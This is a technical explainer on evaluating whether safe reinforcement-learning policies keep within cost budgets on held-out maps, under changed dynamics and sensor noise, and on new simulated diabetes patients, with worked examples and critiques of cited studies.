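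A further experiment, on 1,000 test levels, fits this account. Disagreement among the five agents' value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on 10 levels. It helped less for falls within the next ten steps, and less again after training on 25 levels. But the two settings also differ in algorithm, ensemble size and what the agent sees, so the experiments do not isolate timing as the cause. If timing is the cause, a wheeled robot with momentum is closer to the CoinRun case, because it may have to brake well before it reaches a hazard.

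### Training-set size and cost in MetaDrive

Li and colleagues trained PPO and SAC driving agents on different numbers of generated road maps and tested them on held-out maps. Agents trained on a single map performed far better on that map than on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, success on the test maps rose, crashes and departures from the road became much rarer, and test performance caught up with training performance.

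In those runs, a crash lowered the reward, but a separate experiment by Li and colleagues tracked collisions as a cost. They scattered broken-down cars and traffic cones over the road, assigned a cost of 1 to every step with a collision, and let the agent keep driving afterwards. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, measuring episodic cost in training and in the test for different numbers of training maps. With few maps, both methods had a high test cost even where their training cost was low, so adjusting $\lambda$ during training did not protect PPO-Lagrangian from overfitting to its maps. Training on more varied maps lowered the test cost.

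The paper's table of safe-learning results is harder to interpret. It gives averages over five training runs. The constrained methods trained for 500,000 steps with a cost limit of 1.

| Method | Test cost | Episodes that reach the destination |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, cost subtracted from reward | 3.38 | 80% |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 3.33 | 21% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.82 | 48% |
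| CPO | 1.71 | 21% |

Li and colleagues label these figures as test performance and write that they also evaluated the agents on unseen maps, so the costs very probably come from those maps. All three constrained methods exceed the limit. But the table does not list training cost, so we cannot tell whether they met the limit on their training maps and exceeded it on new ones, or never met it. A policy that only imitated recorded human driving had a test cost of 1.00, right at the limit, and reached its destination in 1% of episodes.

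Later work extends the curve to far more training environments. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 recorded Waymo scenes and tested them on 10,000 unseen ones. They used self-play, in which all the cars in a scene share one policy. With 10,000 training scenes or more, they found no significant gap between training and test. In their main comparison, an average of 0.38% of the agents in a training scene collided with something and 0.26% left the road, compared with 0.44% and 0.31% in a test scene. Collisions reduced the agents' reward, but there was no cost budget, so these results show that the gap can almost close, but not that a Lagrangian method would keep to a budget at the same scale.

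### Adding an out-of-range set

A low test cost on layouts from the training generator may not carry over to a different kind of layout. When Li and colleagues ran their PPO agents on the Waymo cases, agents trained on more generated maps did no better than those trained on fewer, but mixing real cases into the training set raised success on the real test cases. Longer training does not make up for lacking the right kind of variety either. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports on driving policies trained in self-play for 100 billion agent steps. Policies trained with the simpler of two reward functions caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves. Among cars that followed a standard rule-based driving model, their collision rate was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily with more training.

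The tester should therefore add at least one out-of-range set to the three lists, and preferably several that each change one thing. One set might put twice as many hazards on the same floor. Another could keep the number of hazards but move them to regions the training generator seldom or never used. A third could replace round zones with long barriers.

Testing at several crowding densities can show where safety begins to fail, which a single crowded layout cannot. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trains with 3 agents and either 3 or 6 obstacles, then adds agents and obstacles without enlarging the map. Of the methods it compares, only its own stays safe as the number of agents grows.

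For new positions, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, provide a recipe. The agent starts in the middle of the map. In training, the probability of an obstacle at position $x$ falls with its distance from the centre $c$, and in the test it rises:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \propto e^{-\alpha\, d(x,c)}, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x) \propto e^{\alpha\, d(x,c)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

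(Here $d(x,c)$ is a distance, not the cost budget.) The generator places goals in the same way. Moeini and colleagues designed this split because holding out individual goal positions is a weak test. If training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard and test goals on the white ones, every test goal is new, but an agent can reach it by interpolating from what it learned about the neighbouring squares.

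Held-out layouts from an unchanged generator are also within the training range, so a paper that calls them out-of-distribution claims more than it has tested. Moeini and colleagues class the centre-to-edge shift as out-of-distribution. For their running robots, they hold out some velocities from the training range and class those tasks as unseen but in-distribution. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same labels.

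Strictly speaking, even the edge layouts fall within the training distribution, because the training formula gives every position some probability. On a 13×13 grid with $\alpha = 0.5$, each draw is about 42 times as likely to pick a given cell next to the centre as a given corner. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely only as $\alpha$ grows without limit. With dozens of obstacles, though, the small probabilities multiply, so training would almost never produce a typical edge layout. A paper that uses this split should state its $\alpha$, because a small value makes the shift mild.

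*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* applies the split to two navigation robots, with 128 centre-oriented training layouts and 30 edge-oriented test layouts. The robots can't sense a hazard or the goal until they reach it, and each test run has its own budget between 10 and 50. With the Point robot, the baseline policy had a mean test cost of 10.0 and exceeded its budget in 14% of episodes. With the Car, its mean test cost was 14.8 and it exceeded its budget in 21% of episodes. These policies have fixed weights but improve by using the record of earlier episodes on the same layout, so an ordinary frozen policy might well do worse.

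### How test layouts leak into training

Choosing a checkpoint by its test cost is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true expected cost of 27, and the measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the 20 measured costs will average about 23.3. A tester who selects that checkpoint will usually report that it meets a budget of 25, although none of the 20 does. Choosing a checkpoint by its validation cost biases that cost in the same way, so the procedure needs a third list. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem for its main models by always evaluating the final checkpoint.

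The same bias arises when a tester tunes the penalty on the test layouts. In PPO-Lagrangian, the user sets the starting value of $\lambda$, the rate at which it changes and the budget used in training. Training against a budget of 20 to stay under 25 later is legitimate if validation cost guides the choice. But if the tester tries 24, 22 and then 20 until the test cost falls below 25, the test list has become a second validation list. The tester can fix this by drawing a new test list, which takes little effort with a layout generator but may be impossible with a small collection of recorded scenes.

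The algorithm-distillation study handles its own penalty more carefully. Its method makes costly actions less likely by an amount that depends on a multiplier, which needs an upper limit. The study tried eight limits between 0.3 and 1,000 on training tasks only, and chose the largest value up to which reward stayed above 75% of its level without the penalty. During the test, the multiplier continues to adjust in response to costs the policy has already incurred. This adjustment is not leakage, because it is part of the method and the reported cost includes every test episode.

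Overlap between training and test seeds is easy to miss. If a simulator adds 1 to its seed at every reset, a run of 10,000 episodes that starts at seed 0 uses every seed up to 9,999, and a test list that starts at 5,000 repeats training layouts. Different seeds can also produce the same layout. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, found this problem in MetaDrive. With the default setting of 100 scenarios and the seeds they had chosen, the simulator reused some training scenarios for testing without warning. They raised the setting to 10,000 and tested on seeds 10,000 to 10,019. Comparing seed numbers would not have revealed the original overlap, so a tester should save the position of every object in every layout and search for duplicates across the training and test lists.

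Tetteh and Fleming's results also show that separating training layouts from test layouts is not enough to settle whether a method improves safety. Their method adds a danger score from a pretrained vision-language model to PPO-Lagrangian. On MetaDrive's medium difficulty, they report that it cut the share of held-out episodes costing more than four times the budget from 41% to 26% (95% interval for the reduction: 5 to 26 percentage points). A later evaluation, in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), found 26% without the method and 28% with it, and the interval for the difference included zero. On hard maps the rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. However, 28.6% of the method's episodes there had no cost and hardly any reward, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that barely moved.

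## Testing changed masses, disturbances and sensor noise

A held-out layout changes the robot's surroundings but not its body, motors or sensors. These also change in use, when the robot picks up a load, its battery runs down, or dust covers a sensor. Such changes vary in degree, so a tester can run a perturbation sweep, which sets them to a series of values to find where the robot starts to exceed the budget.

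### The sweep, step by step

1. Freeze the policy and everything that processes its inputs. Many training programs rescale observations by a running average. If that average keeps updating during the test, the policy's inputs drift along with the change under test.
2. Choose one parameter and a range with a physical justification. If the robot will carry up to 2 kg, the range runs from no load to 2 kg. For a sensor, the manufacturer's error figures give a range.
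3. Mark the training range. For a policy that trained at a single mass, this is a single point.
4. Run the same environment seeds at every value, so that harder layouts at one value cannot pass for an effect of the parameter. The simulator should draw layouts and noise from separate random number generators. If they share one, each noise value shifts the later draws and the layouts no longer match.
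5. Plot cost and reward against the parameter, and draw the budget as a horizontal line.
6. Report the interval around the training value in which the budget holds, together with the spacing of the tested values.

For the wheeled robot from the opening example, which trained at one mass with a budget of 25, a sweep might give these (invented) results:

| Mass relative to training | Episodic cost | Reward |
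|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 24 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 24.7 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 27 | 18 |
| 1.3 | 30 | 16 |
| 1.6 | 41 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 9 | 1 |

The budget holds from 0.8 to 1.1 times the training mass. No lower masses were tested, and the true upper limit lies between 1.1 and 1.2. At twice the mass, cost is back under 25, but the reward of 1 shows that the motors can hardly move the robot, so this value does not belong in the interval. In the opening example, mass and hazard positions both changed, and cost rose from 24 to 31. Here, with the layouts unchanged, 30% more mass raises cost to 30, so mass alone could explain most of that rise.

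The range of test conditions needs a physical justification because almost any policy fails under some conditions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws gravity for some walking tasks from between 9.81 and 19.82 m/s², up to about twice its value on Earth. The upper end is useful for comparing algorithms under stress, but a robot that fails there may still be safe everywhere its owner will use it.

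The size of the noise also depends on the units. A standard deviation of 0.1 on every observation means 10 cm for a distance in metres and almost 6 degrees for an angle in radians. One of these may be much noisier than the real sensor and the other much less noisy, so it makes more sense to scale the noise to each sensor and then test a range of multipliers applied to all of them.

### A quadrotor that is 20% too heavy

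The simplest machine in safe-control-gym, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, shows how a modest error in mass can break a safety limit. Yuan and colleagues give its vertical acceleration as

$$\ddot{z} = \frac{T}{m} - g,$$

where $T$ is the total thrust, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². To hover, the thrust has to equal the weight. Suppose a policy applies the hover thrust for the nominal mass, $T = m_0 g$, but the quadrotor carries a load and its true mass is $1.2\,m_0$. Then

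$$\ddot{z} = \frac{m_0 g}{1.2\, m_0} - g = -\frac{g}{6} \approx -1.6 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

Starting from rest, a quadrotor that is 20% too heavy accelerates downwards at about 1.6 m/s² and falls 0.2 m in $\sqrt{2 \times 0.2 / 1.6} \approx 0.5$ seconds. If nothing corrects the fall, it crosses a safety limit 0.2 m below the target height in that time. The opposite error is slightly worse, because a quadrotor that is 20% too light accelerates upwards at $g/4$, or about 2.5 m/s², and rises 0.2 m in 0.4 seconds. A sweep should therefore include masses above and below the nominal value wherever both errors are possible.

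A policy that observes its height would add thrust as the quadrotor sank. A simple rule of this kind is

$$T = m_0\,(g - kz - b\dot{z}),$$

where $z$ is the height above the target, $k$ sets the strength of the correction and $b$ damps the motion. The quadrotor then comes to rest where thrust equals its true weight:

$$z = -\frac{g}{k}\left(\frac{m}{m_0} - 1\right).$$

With $k = 10$ per second squared, 20% extra mass leaves it 0.196 m below the target, just inside the limit. With 25% extra mass, it settles 0.245 m below and incurs a cost at nearly every remaining step. If the damping is strong enough to prevent overshoot, cost jumps from zero to almost the maximum within a 5% change in mass. A sweep in steps of 20% would show that there is a jump, but not exactly where. After a coarse sweep, the tester should test more masses between the last one that met the budget and the first one that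 didn't.

Controllers that plan ahead can fail for the same reason. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) simulated a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a controller that picks actions by predicting their results. They set the controller's model to 150% of the true mass and rotational inertia. The model predicted a fairly shallow path at full thrust, and the quadrotor quickly broke its position limit. A second controller started from the same wrong model but stayed within bounds, because it corrected the model with 80 seconds of flight data and kept further from the limit where its predictions were less certain. The simulation tested only one size of error, so it doesn't show how large an error the first controller would tolerate.

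### Testing parameters in pairs

A sweep that varies one parameter and keeps the others at their nominal values can miss changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose the quadrotor's motors can produce thrust of at most 1.5 times its nominal weight. With 30% more mass, it needs 1.3 times its nominal weight in thrust to hover, so it can still fly. With a weak battery that cuts maximum thrust by 20%, to 1.2 times the nominal weight, it can still hover at its nominal mass. Both single sweeps would therefore pass, but with both changes at once the quadrotor needs more thrust than its motors can produce, and it sinks whatever the policy does.

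Five parameters make ten pairs, and testing every pair on a seven-by-seven grid takes 490 test conditions. Testing only the ends of each range takes four combinations per pair, or 40 in total. The tester then compares the rise in cost for each combination with the sum of the rises from each change alone. If extra mass alone adds 3 to the cost and weak motors alone add 4, the expected rise is 7. A rise of 30 would show a strong interaction and justify a full grid for that pair. Testing only the ends can miss a failure in the middle of the range when cost doesn't rise steadily, as with the robot that was too heavy to move. The ends should therefore be values at which the robot still does its task.

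### The cart-pole sweeps of 2021

In early examples of the method, Yuan and colleagues swept pole length and motor noise to compare five controllers on balancing a cart-pole. Two of these, LQR and GP-MPC, compute their actions from equations of motion, which GP-MPC also corrects using data. The other three are learned policies: ordinary PPO, PPO trained with randomly varied pole lengths, and RAP, which trains against a group of adversaries that disturb the motor commands.

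LQR and GP-MPC appeared to lose less performance than the learned policies when the pole length was wrong. Varying the length in training made PPO more robust. RAP performed well under motor noise, which resembles what it had trained against, but was less robust to a wrong pole length. The comparison between LQR and GP-MPC and the learned policies is less clear under noise. The paper calls LQR and GP-MPC "no less resilient" than PPO or RAP, but then suggests that GP-MPC's performance dropped because it acts less often, which lets the noise accumulate.

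Yuan and colleagues discuss these results as measures of control performance. They report time spent in violation only in a separate experiment, which varies the amount of training data instead. How well a controller balances the pole does not determine whether the cart stays within its limits, so the sweeps show which controllers coped with which change, but not whether a cost budget held.

The equations of motion suggest why RAP's robustness to noise did not carry over. When the pole is nearly upright and turning slowly, its angular acceleration is approximately

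$$\ddot{\theta} \approx \frac{g\theta - F/M}{\kappa\, l},$$

where $\theta$ is its angle from vertical, $F$ the force on the cart, $M$ the total mass, $l$ half the pole's length and $\kappa$ a constant that depends on the masses. Motor noise adds a random amount to $F$. It makes one push too strong and the next too weak, so the errors partly cancel. Halving the pole's length doubles the whole expression. The pole falls away twice as fast from any given angle and also turns twice as much for any given push. A policy that learned on the longer pole makes the same kind of error at every step.

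RAP's adversaries can also push persistently in one direction, but they can only change $F$, and no change in $F$ fully reproduces the effect of a different pole length, because the force that would give the pole the right motion would give the cart the wrong one. For the quadrotor, however, 20% more mass has exactly the same effect on acceleration as motors that deliver 83% of the commanded thrust. Training against a motor disturbance of that size would therefore prepare a policy for the extra mass.

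Zubia and colleagues (2024) use disturbed actions in this way in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*. They train a guide policy with the disturbances in a controlled environment, where violations do no harm, and then use it to train a student policy in an environment with unknown dynamics. Earlier methods made this transfer safe as long as the dynamics that matter for safety stayed the same. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) aim to guarantee safety when those dynamics change, and report that their policies remained safe in the new environment. The cart-pole results are a reason to test such policies on parameters that a motor disturbance can imitate and on some that it cannot.

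### Budgets under dynamics missing from training

As and colleagues measured cost itself. Besides their two real robots, they used six simulated tasks whose test dynamics differ from those in training. Five tasks change an additional parameter at test time, such as mass or motor strength, that stayed fixed in training. In the sixth, a race car trains on a simplified model of steering and is tested on one that includes tyre forces and more detailed motor behaviour.

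Policies trained on a single set of dynamics exceeded the budget in all six tasks, as did policies trained with domain randomization. The variant with a penalty where the simulated dynamics disagree met the budget in all six. As and colleagues also plotted the cost generalization gap, and domain randomization underestimated the test cost in every task. Domain randomization alone was also unsafe on a cart-pole task with a different kind of training algorithm, a version of PPO that keeps a running total of the cost and reduces the reward once the total passes the budget.

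Training on a wider range does not always solve this problem. On the simulated race car, As and colleagues extended the range of the throttle parameter in stages from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still exceeded the budget. Probably no throttle value reproduces the tyre forces that the training model lacks. A perturbation sweep has the same weakness, because a value inside the marked training range matches the training conditions only if everything else does too.

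Another remedy is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried 7.5 and 0 for the real car. The smaller budgets reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm found no policy that met it. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, even in situations that the simulator predicts well, whereas the penalty adds it mainly in those the simulator predicts badly.

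For real robots, As and colleagues recommend starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it over successive trials until the cost comes close to the budget. The first trial tests the method on an unseen system, but the last result is not held out, because by then the tester has tuned the method on that robot.

### Noise in Robust Gymnasium's safety tasks

Gu and colleagues tested safety on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, comparing CRPO with PCRPO, a later method that balances reward updates against safety updates. They added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to either the robot's actions or the cost that the algorithm observes.

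CRPO's performance fell quickly once Gu and colleagues added noise. PCRPO held up better, and they report that it performed better with noise than without. The paper shows reward and cost only as curves, without numerical results, so readers can rank the two methods but can't estimate how much cost rose. The cost limit was 0.04, so the results can't be compared with those from studies that use a limit of 25. The main text says the noise was added to the actions, but the appendix, describing the same plots, says it was added to the observations and that the reward of both methods fell.

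The noise was present during both training and testing, so the experiment measures whether an algorithm can learn a safe policy in a noisy environment, not whether a policy trained without noise stays within budget when noise appears. Robust Gymnasium supports both designs, but Gu and colleagues tested the safety algorithms only with noise in training. They tried both designs with ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to observations or actions. Reward fell faster as the noise grew, particularly when PPO had trained without it. If cost behaves similarly, the Walker2d results underestimate the harm unexpected noise would do.

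Noise on the observed cost is worth testing only in training, where it can cause CRPO to raise reward when it should lower cost, or the reverse. If the policy is frozen, the noise changes only the recorded costs.

Simulators usually clip each motor command to a permitted range, often from −1 to 1. If a policy commands full power and the simulator adds noise before clipping, clipping removes the upward errors but keeps the downward ones. Zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 then lowers the average command from 1 to about 0.88. A report should therefore specify whether the simulator adds motor noise before or after clipping.

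### Computing cost from the true state

When observations are noisy, the simulator holds two versions of the situation: the true state $s_t$ and the altered one, $\tilde{s}_t$, that the policy receives. The policy chooses an action from $\tilde{s}_t$, and motor noise may turn that action $a_t$ into a different one, $\tilde{a}_t$. Cost should depend on what physically happened:

$$c_t = c(s_t, \tilde{a}_t), \quad \text{not} \quad c(\tilde{s}_t, a_t).$$

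Suppose a policy keeps its robot at a measured distance of 5 cm outside a hazard zone, but a faulty sensor overstates the distance by 10 cm. The robot is actually 5 cm inside the zone. If it drives along the edge for 200 steps, it violates the safety constraint 200 times, but a violation count based on the same faulty readings is 0.

Random errors can instead make the measured cost too high. If the robot is 5 cm outside the zone and the readings have a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 31% of them will place it inside. Over 200 steps at that distance, a cost computed from the readings would be about 62, when the true cost is 0. These errors don't average out, because no step can have a negative cost to offset the false violations.

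Noise added to the cost signal averages out over many episodes, but it can still make the total for a single episode unreliable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 per step, the error in the total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 9.5, against a budget of 25. Any figure for the worst episodes would then partly reflect which episodes had the largest errors.

In a simulator, it is safest to calculate cost from the simulated positions and then add noise to the observations. Mistakes are most likely when a tester writes a new cost function that takes the observation as input, because it works correctly only while the observation has no noise. A quick check is to replay a fixed list of actions with and without sensor noise. The true path is identical in both runs, so the costs should be too.

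Testers can't directly observe a real machine's true state, so they need either a measurement much more accurate than the policy's own sensors or a cost that is easy to measure. As and colleagues tracked their race car with motion capture. For the four-legged robot, they assigned a cost of 1 whenever any joint came too close to the end of its range. They chose this constraint because the robot measures its joint angles accurately without further estimation.

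### Random noise and worst-case noise

A policy that stays within budget under random noise may still fail under errors of the same size that all act in the same direction. A constant downward push that accelerates the quadrotor at 1.6 m/s², as a steady wind or a miscalibrated motor can produce, moves it 20 cm in half a second. Independent random pushes, 50 per second with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s², mostly cancel. If the policy makes no correction, the displacement after half a second has a standard deviation of about 5 cm, and the chance of a 20 cm drop is roughly 1 in 100,000. A test with a few hundred starts under this noise would almost certainly miss it.

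To ask about the worst case at all, the tester has to set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of each error, because Gaussian noise has no largest value. For any random noise that respects the limit,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[J_C(\pi, \delta)\right] \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon} J_C(\pi, \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the sequence of errors. The average cost under random noise is thus a lower bound on the worst-case cost, and gives no upper bound. More random episodes make the estimate of the average more precise without closing the gap between the two sides.

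Gu and colleagues trained PPO on the Ant robot while a large language model, given the current observations and reward, altered the observations to disrupt it. The alterations had to stay between 0.2 and 0.8. They reduced PPO's reward more than uniform random noise from the same range did, even though that noise was harsher than usual because it averaged 0.5 instead of 0. Altering the observations every 100 steps reduced reward more than altering them every 500. But the experiment doesn't measure cost, and lowering reward is a poor substitute for raising cost, because an adversary that makes a robot stand still destroys its reward but may make it perfectly safe.

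In a safety test, the adversary should therefore maximize cost. One way is to freeze the policy and train a second one to choose sensor or motor errors within the limit $\varepsilon$, with the robot's cost as its reward. If the second policy pushes the cost over budget, the tester has a counterexample. If it fails, a stronger adversary might still succeed, so the highest cost found is only a lower bound on the worst case.

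An upper bound requires a proof. According to Brunke and colleagues, robust control guarantees stability for every disturbance within a bound specified in advance, mostly for linear systems. Reachability analysis also needs a known bound on the disturbance. It treats control as a game against the disturbance and computes the states from which a controller can keep the system safe under any disturbance within that bound. The calculation becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows, though Brunke and colleagues cite an extension that handled a quadrotor with ten state variables.

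## A worked example with simulated diabetes patients

A perturbation sweep needs a parameter that the tester can change in steps. But people with diabetes differ in many ways at once, such as how fast they absorb a meal and how strongly insulin lowers their blood glucose, and a policy that advises them can't observe most of these differences directly. The study by Kwon and colleagues tests how eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms handle such differences, and it gives enough detail for readers to check which conclusions its results support.

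### One training patient per cohort

Kwon and colleagues simulate ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. They simulate each group in three diabetes settings: type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. This gives nine cohorts of ten patients. In type 1 the simulated body makes no insulin, and in type 2 it makes some but responds to it weakly.

Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time until the next scheduled meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin and an amount to eat, either of which can be zero. The simulator blocks some of these recommendations. For example, it gives no insulin when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, and it allows at most eight doses a day. The results therefore measure the policy together with these safeguards, and the policy alone might do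 worse.

Each policy trains on patient 1 of a cohort and is then used, with its weights frozen, to advise patients 2 to 10. Eight algorithms, nine cohorts and three training seeds make 216 policies. Each trains for 5 million steps, or more than 47 simulated years with the same patient.

A policy fitted to one patient can fail on another because patients respond differently to insulin. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL, so two units bring it from 150 to 90. If a new patient's glucose falls by 45 mg/dL per unit, the same dose brings it from 150 to 60, which is too low. Because training covered only one patient, every new patient tests the policy outside its training range.

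### Time in range and the risk index

The study's two main measures come from medicine. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to *Time in range*, a review of the measure, a 2019 consensus set a target of more than 70% for most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The consensus also recommends less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. These limits matter because time in range does not distinguish low glucose from high, as *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* points out. It also doesn't reflect severity, so an hour at 40 mg/dL counts the same as an hour at 185.

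The risk index takes severity into account. It is the average over time of

$$r(G) = 10\left[1.509\left((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\right)\right]^2,$$

where $G$ is glucose in mg/dL. *Diabetes Technology* explains the purpose of the logarithm: glucose can range from 20 to 600 mg/dL, with readings skewed towards the high end, and the formula makes the scale symmetric. Risk is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. It is about 22 at both 50 and 250, so a reading 20 mg/dL below the target range counts as much as one 70 mg/dL above it.

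Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety constraints. A patient can meet both and still be in danger. For example, someone who spends 12% of each day at 40 mg/dL and the rest at 112.5 mg/dL has a time in range of 88% and a risk index of 4.4. That patient spends almost three hours a day far below 54 mg/dL, where the consensus limit is about 14 minutes. A patient can also exceed the risk index limit without having serious lows. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* notes that a high score on the low-glucose part of the index may come from many mild lows or a few serious ones.

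### Clinical measures instead of cost

The algorithms did not train on either measure. In training, the cost at each step is 0.35 times a weighted sum of penalties for low glucose, high glucose and certain trends, and the cost limit is 100 for a one-day episode. For steady glucose between 180 and 250 mg/dL, the formula reduces to

$$c = 0.35 \times \frac{G - 180}{50}.$$

A patient who stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would incur a cost of 0.343 per step. If the limit applies to the undiscounted sum over the day's 288 steps, the total of about 99 is within it, even though time in range is 0%. A policy that produced this result would count as safe if judged only by its test cost.

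Clinical measures avoid the problem because they don't depend on weights that the simulator's designers chose. Doctors already use them, and time in range has published targets. Using these measures also lets readers compare the study with others that define cost differently.

The drawback is that the results don't show whether the policies stayed within the cost budget on new patients. Kwon and colleagues plot cost during training, but for the new patients they report clinical measures rather than cost against the limit of 100. Their "safety generalization gap" is therefore a change in time in range or risk, not in cost. They defend the substitution by showing that lower cost goes with lower risk across their trained policies, but this correlation doesn't show what risk index corresponds to a cost of 100. Reporting cost on the new patients alongside the clinical measures would have answered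 both questions.

The reward in this study mainly measures how much an action reduces predicted risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. Actions that earn more reward therefore usually lower the cost too. In a typical navigation task, by contrast, a robot can often earn more reward by cutting through a hazard. The gap found in this study may be a different size in tasks where reward and safety conflict.

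### Results on the new patients

The table gives results for six of the eight algorithms without any runtime protection, averaged over cohorts and training seeds. Five of them appeared in the opening comparison. The sixth, PCPO, updates the policy to raise reward and then moves it back towards policies that satisfy the constraint.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
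|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29% | 75.20% | −10.09 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79% | 74.43% | −8.37 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | −10.55 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | −12.66 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | −10.45 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | +2.01 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

PPO-Lagrangian loses about 10 points, so a new patient spends roughly 2.4 more hours a day outside the target range than the training patient. The two algorithms missing from the table, RCPO and CUP, lose 8.89 and 11.66 points. Every algorithm except PCPO loses between 8.4 and 12.7 points, and its risk index rises.

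All seven of these algorithms meet both of the paper's example thresholds on their training patients but miss both on the new patients. All seven still stay above the consensus target of 70% there, so a tester who used only that target would have passed them despite the decline.

The appendix suggests that low glucose is the main problem. For PPO-Lagrangian on new patients, it reports low-glucose event frequencies of 13.3% in type 1 diabetes, 6.2% in type 2 with a pump and 17.4% in type 2 without one. High-glucose events are at 2.4% or less in all three settings. These percentages can't be compared with the consensus limit of 4% of time spent with low glucose, because they aren't shares of time. If they were, they and time in range would add up to 100%, but the totals are between 89% and 95%.

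The appendix also leaves the size of the gap in doubt, though its direction is more certain. It gives PPO-Lagrangian's time in range on new patients as 78.72%, 80.06% and 77.55% in the three diabetes settings. The main table gives 75.20% overall, which is lower than all three figures and so cannot be a weighted average of them. Using their unweighted average, 78.8%, would reduce the loss from 10.1 points to 6.5. The paper does not explain the difference. If the appendix figures are right, all seven algorithms still decline, by between 5 and 12 points, and still miss both thresholds, though CPO misses the one for time in range by less than a tenth of a point.

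A further experiment varies how often patients follow the advice. Without a runtime shield, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range falls from 78.8% when patients always follow the advice to 75.8% when they follow it half the time. This 3-point loss is smaller than either estimate of the effect of a new patient. The paper also tests a shield that forecasts glucose and lowers the probability of actions that look dangerous. For PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the shield raised time in range by about 14 points in type 2 diabetes with a pump and by 4 to 8 points in the other settings.

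### Why PCPO's gap looks best

PCPO keeps its training patients in range only 36.74% of the time, with a risk index above 20, which Kwon and colleagues rightly call a training failure. Ranking the algorithms by the gap between training and new patients would still put PCPO first, because it is the only one whose time in range improves on new patients, and its risk index also falls slightly. But PCPO was already so unsafe on its training patients that it had little room to get worse. The 2-point gain in time in range may also be chance, since the result on the training patients has a standard deviation of 1.84 points over just three training seeds.

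PCPO's true performance may be worse than these figures suggest. Its test runs took about 2 seconds of computing time, while the other algorithms' took about 10. PCPO's episodes may have ended early, because the simulator stops an episode when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. If so, its time in range covers only the period before the patient reached one of those extremes.

Ranking by the gap also puts the algorithms that did learn in the wrong order. TRPO-Lagrangian has the smallest gap of the seven, but CPO, whose gap is 2 points larger, keeps new patients in range for longer and has a lower risk index. CUP has the second-largest gap and the highest time in range on new patients, 77.70%. A tester choosing a policy for new patients should first discard those that fail on the training patient, then compare the rest by their results on new patients.

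### Longer episodes

Training episodes last one day and test episodes last seven. The slides by Kwon and colleagues list the new patients and the longer episodes as two separate tests, so it is unclear whether the main table mixes them.

A longer test episode can put the policy in situations it never met in training. Each training day begins from a reset, but the second day of a seven-day test begins with whatever glucose, insulin and undigested food the policy left from the first. Suppose a policy keeps its training patient in range 90% of the time on the first day and 80% on each later day. Its seven-day average is 81.4%, almost 9 points below its one-day result, even though the patient is the same. Comparing totals from episodes of different lengths would be more misleading with an episodic cost, because a policy that incurs 90 a day stays under a daily limit of 100 but accumulates 630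 in a week.

In the appendix, Kwon and colleagues write that their results on the training patients also come from seven-day episodes. They mention this while comparing reward with clinical measures, not in their discussion of the main table, but it very probably applies there too. Both columns then use the same episode length, and the gap reflects the change of patient. For PPO-Lagrangian, the available results are:

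| Time in range | One-day episodes | Seven-day episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients | Not reported | 85.29% |
| New patients | Not reported | 75.20% |

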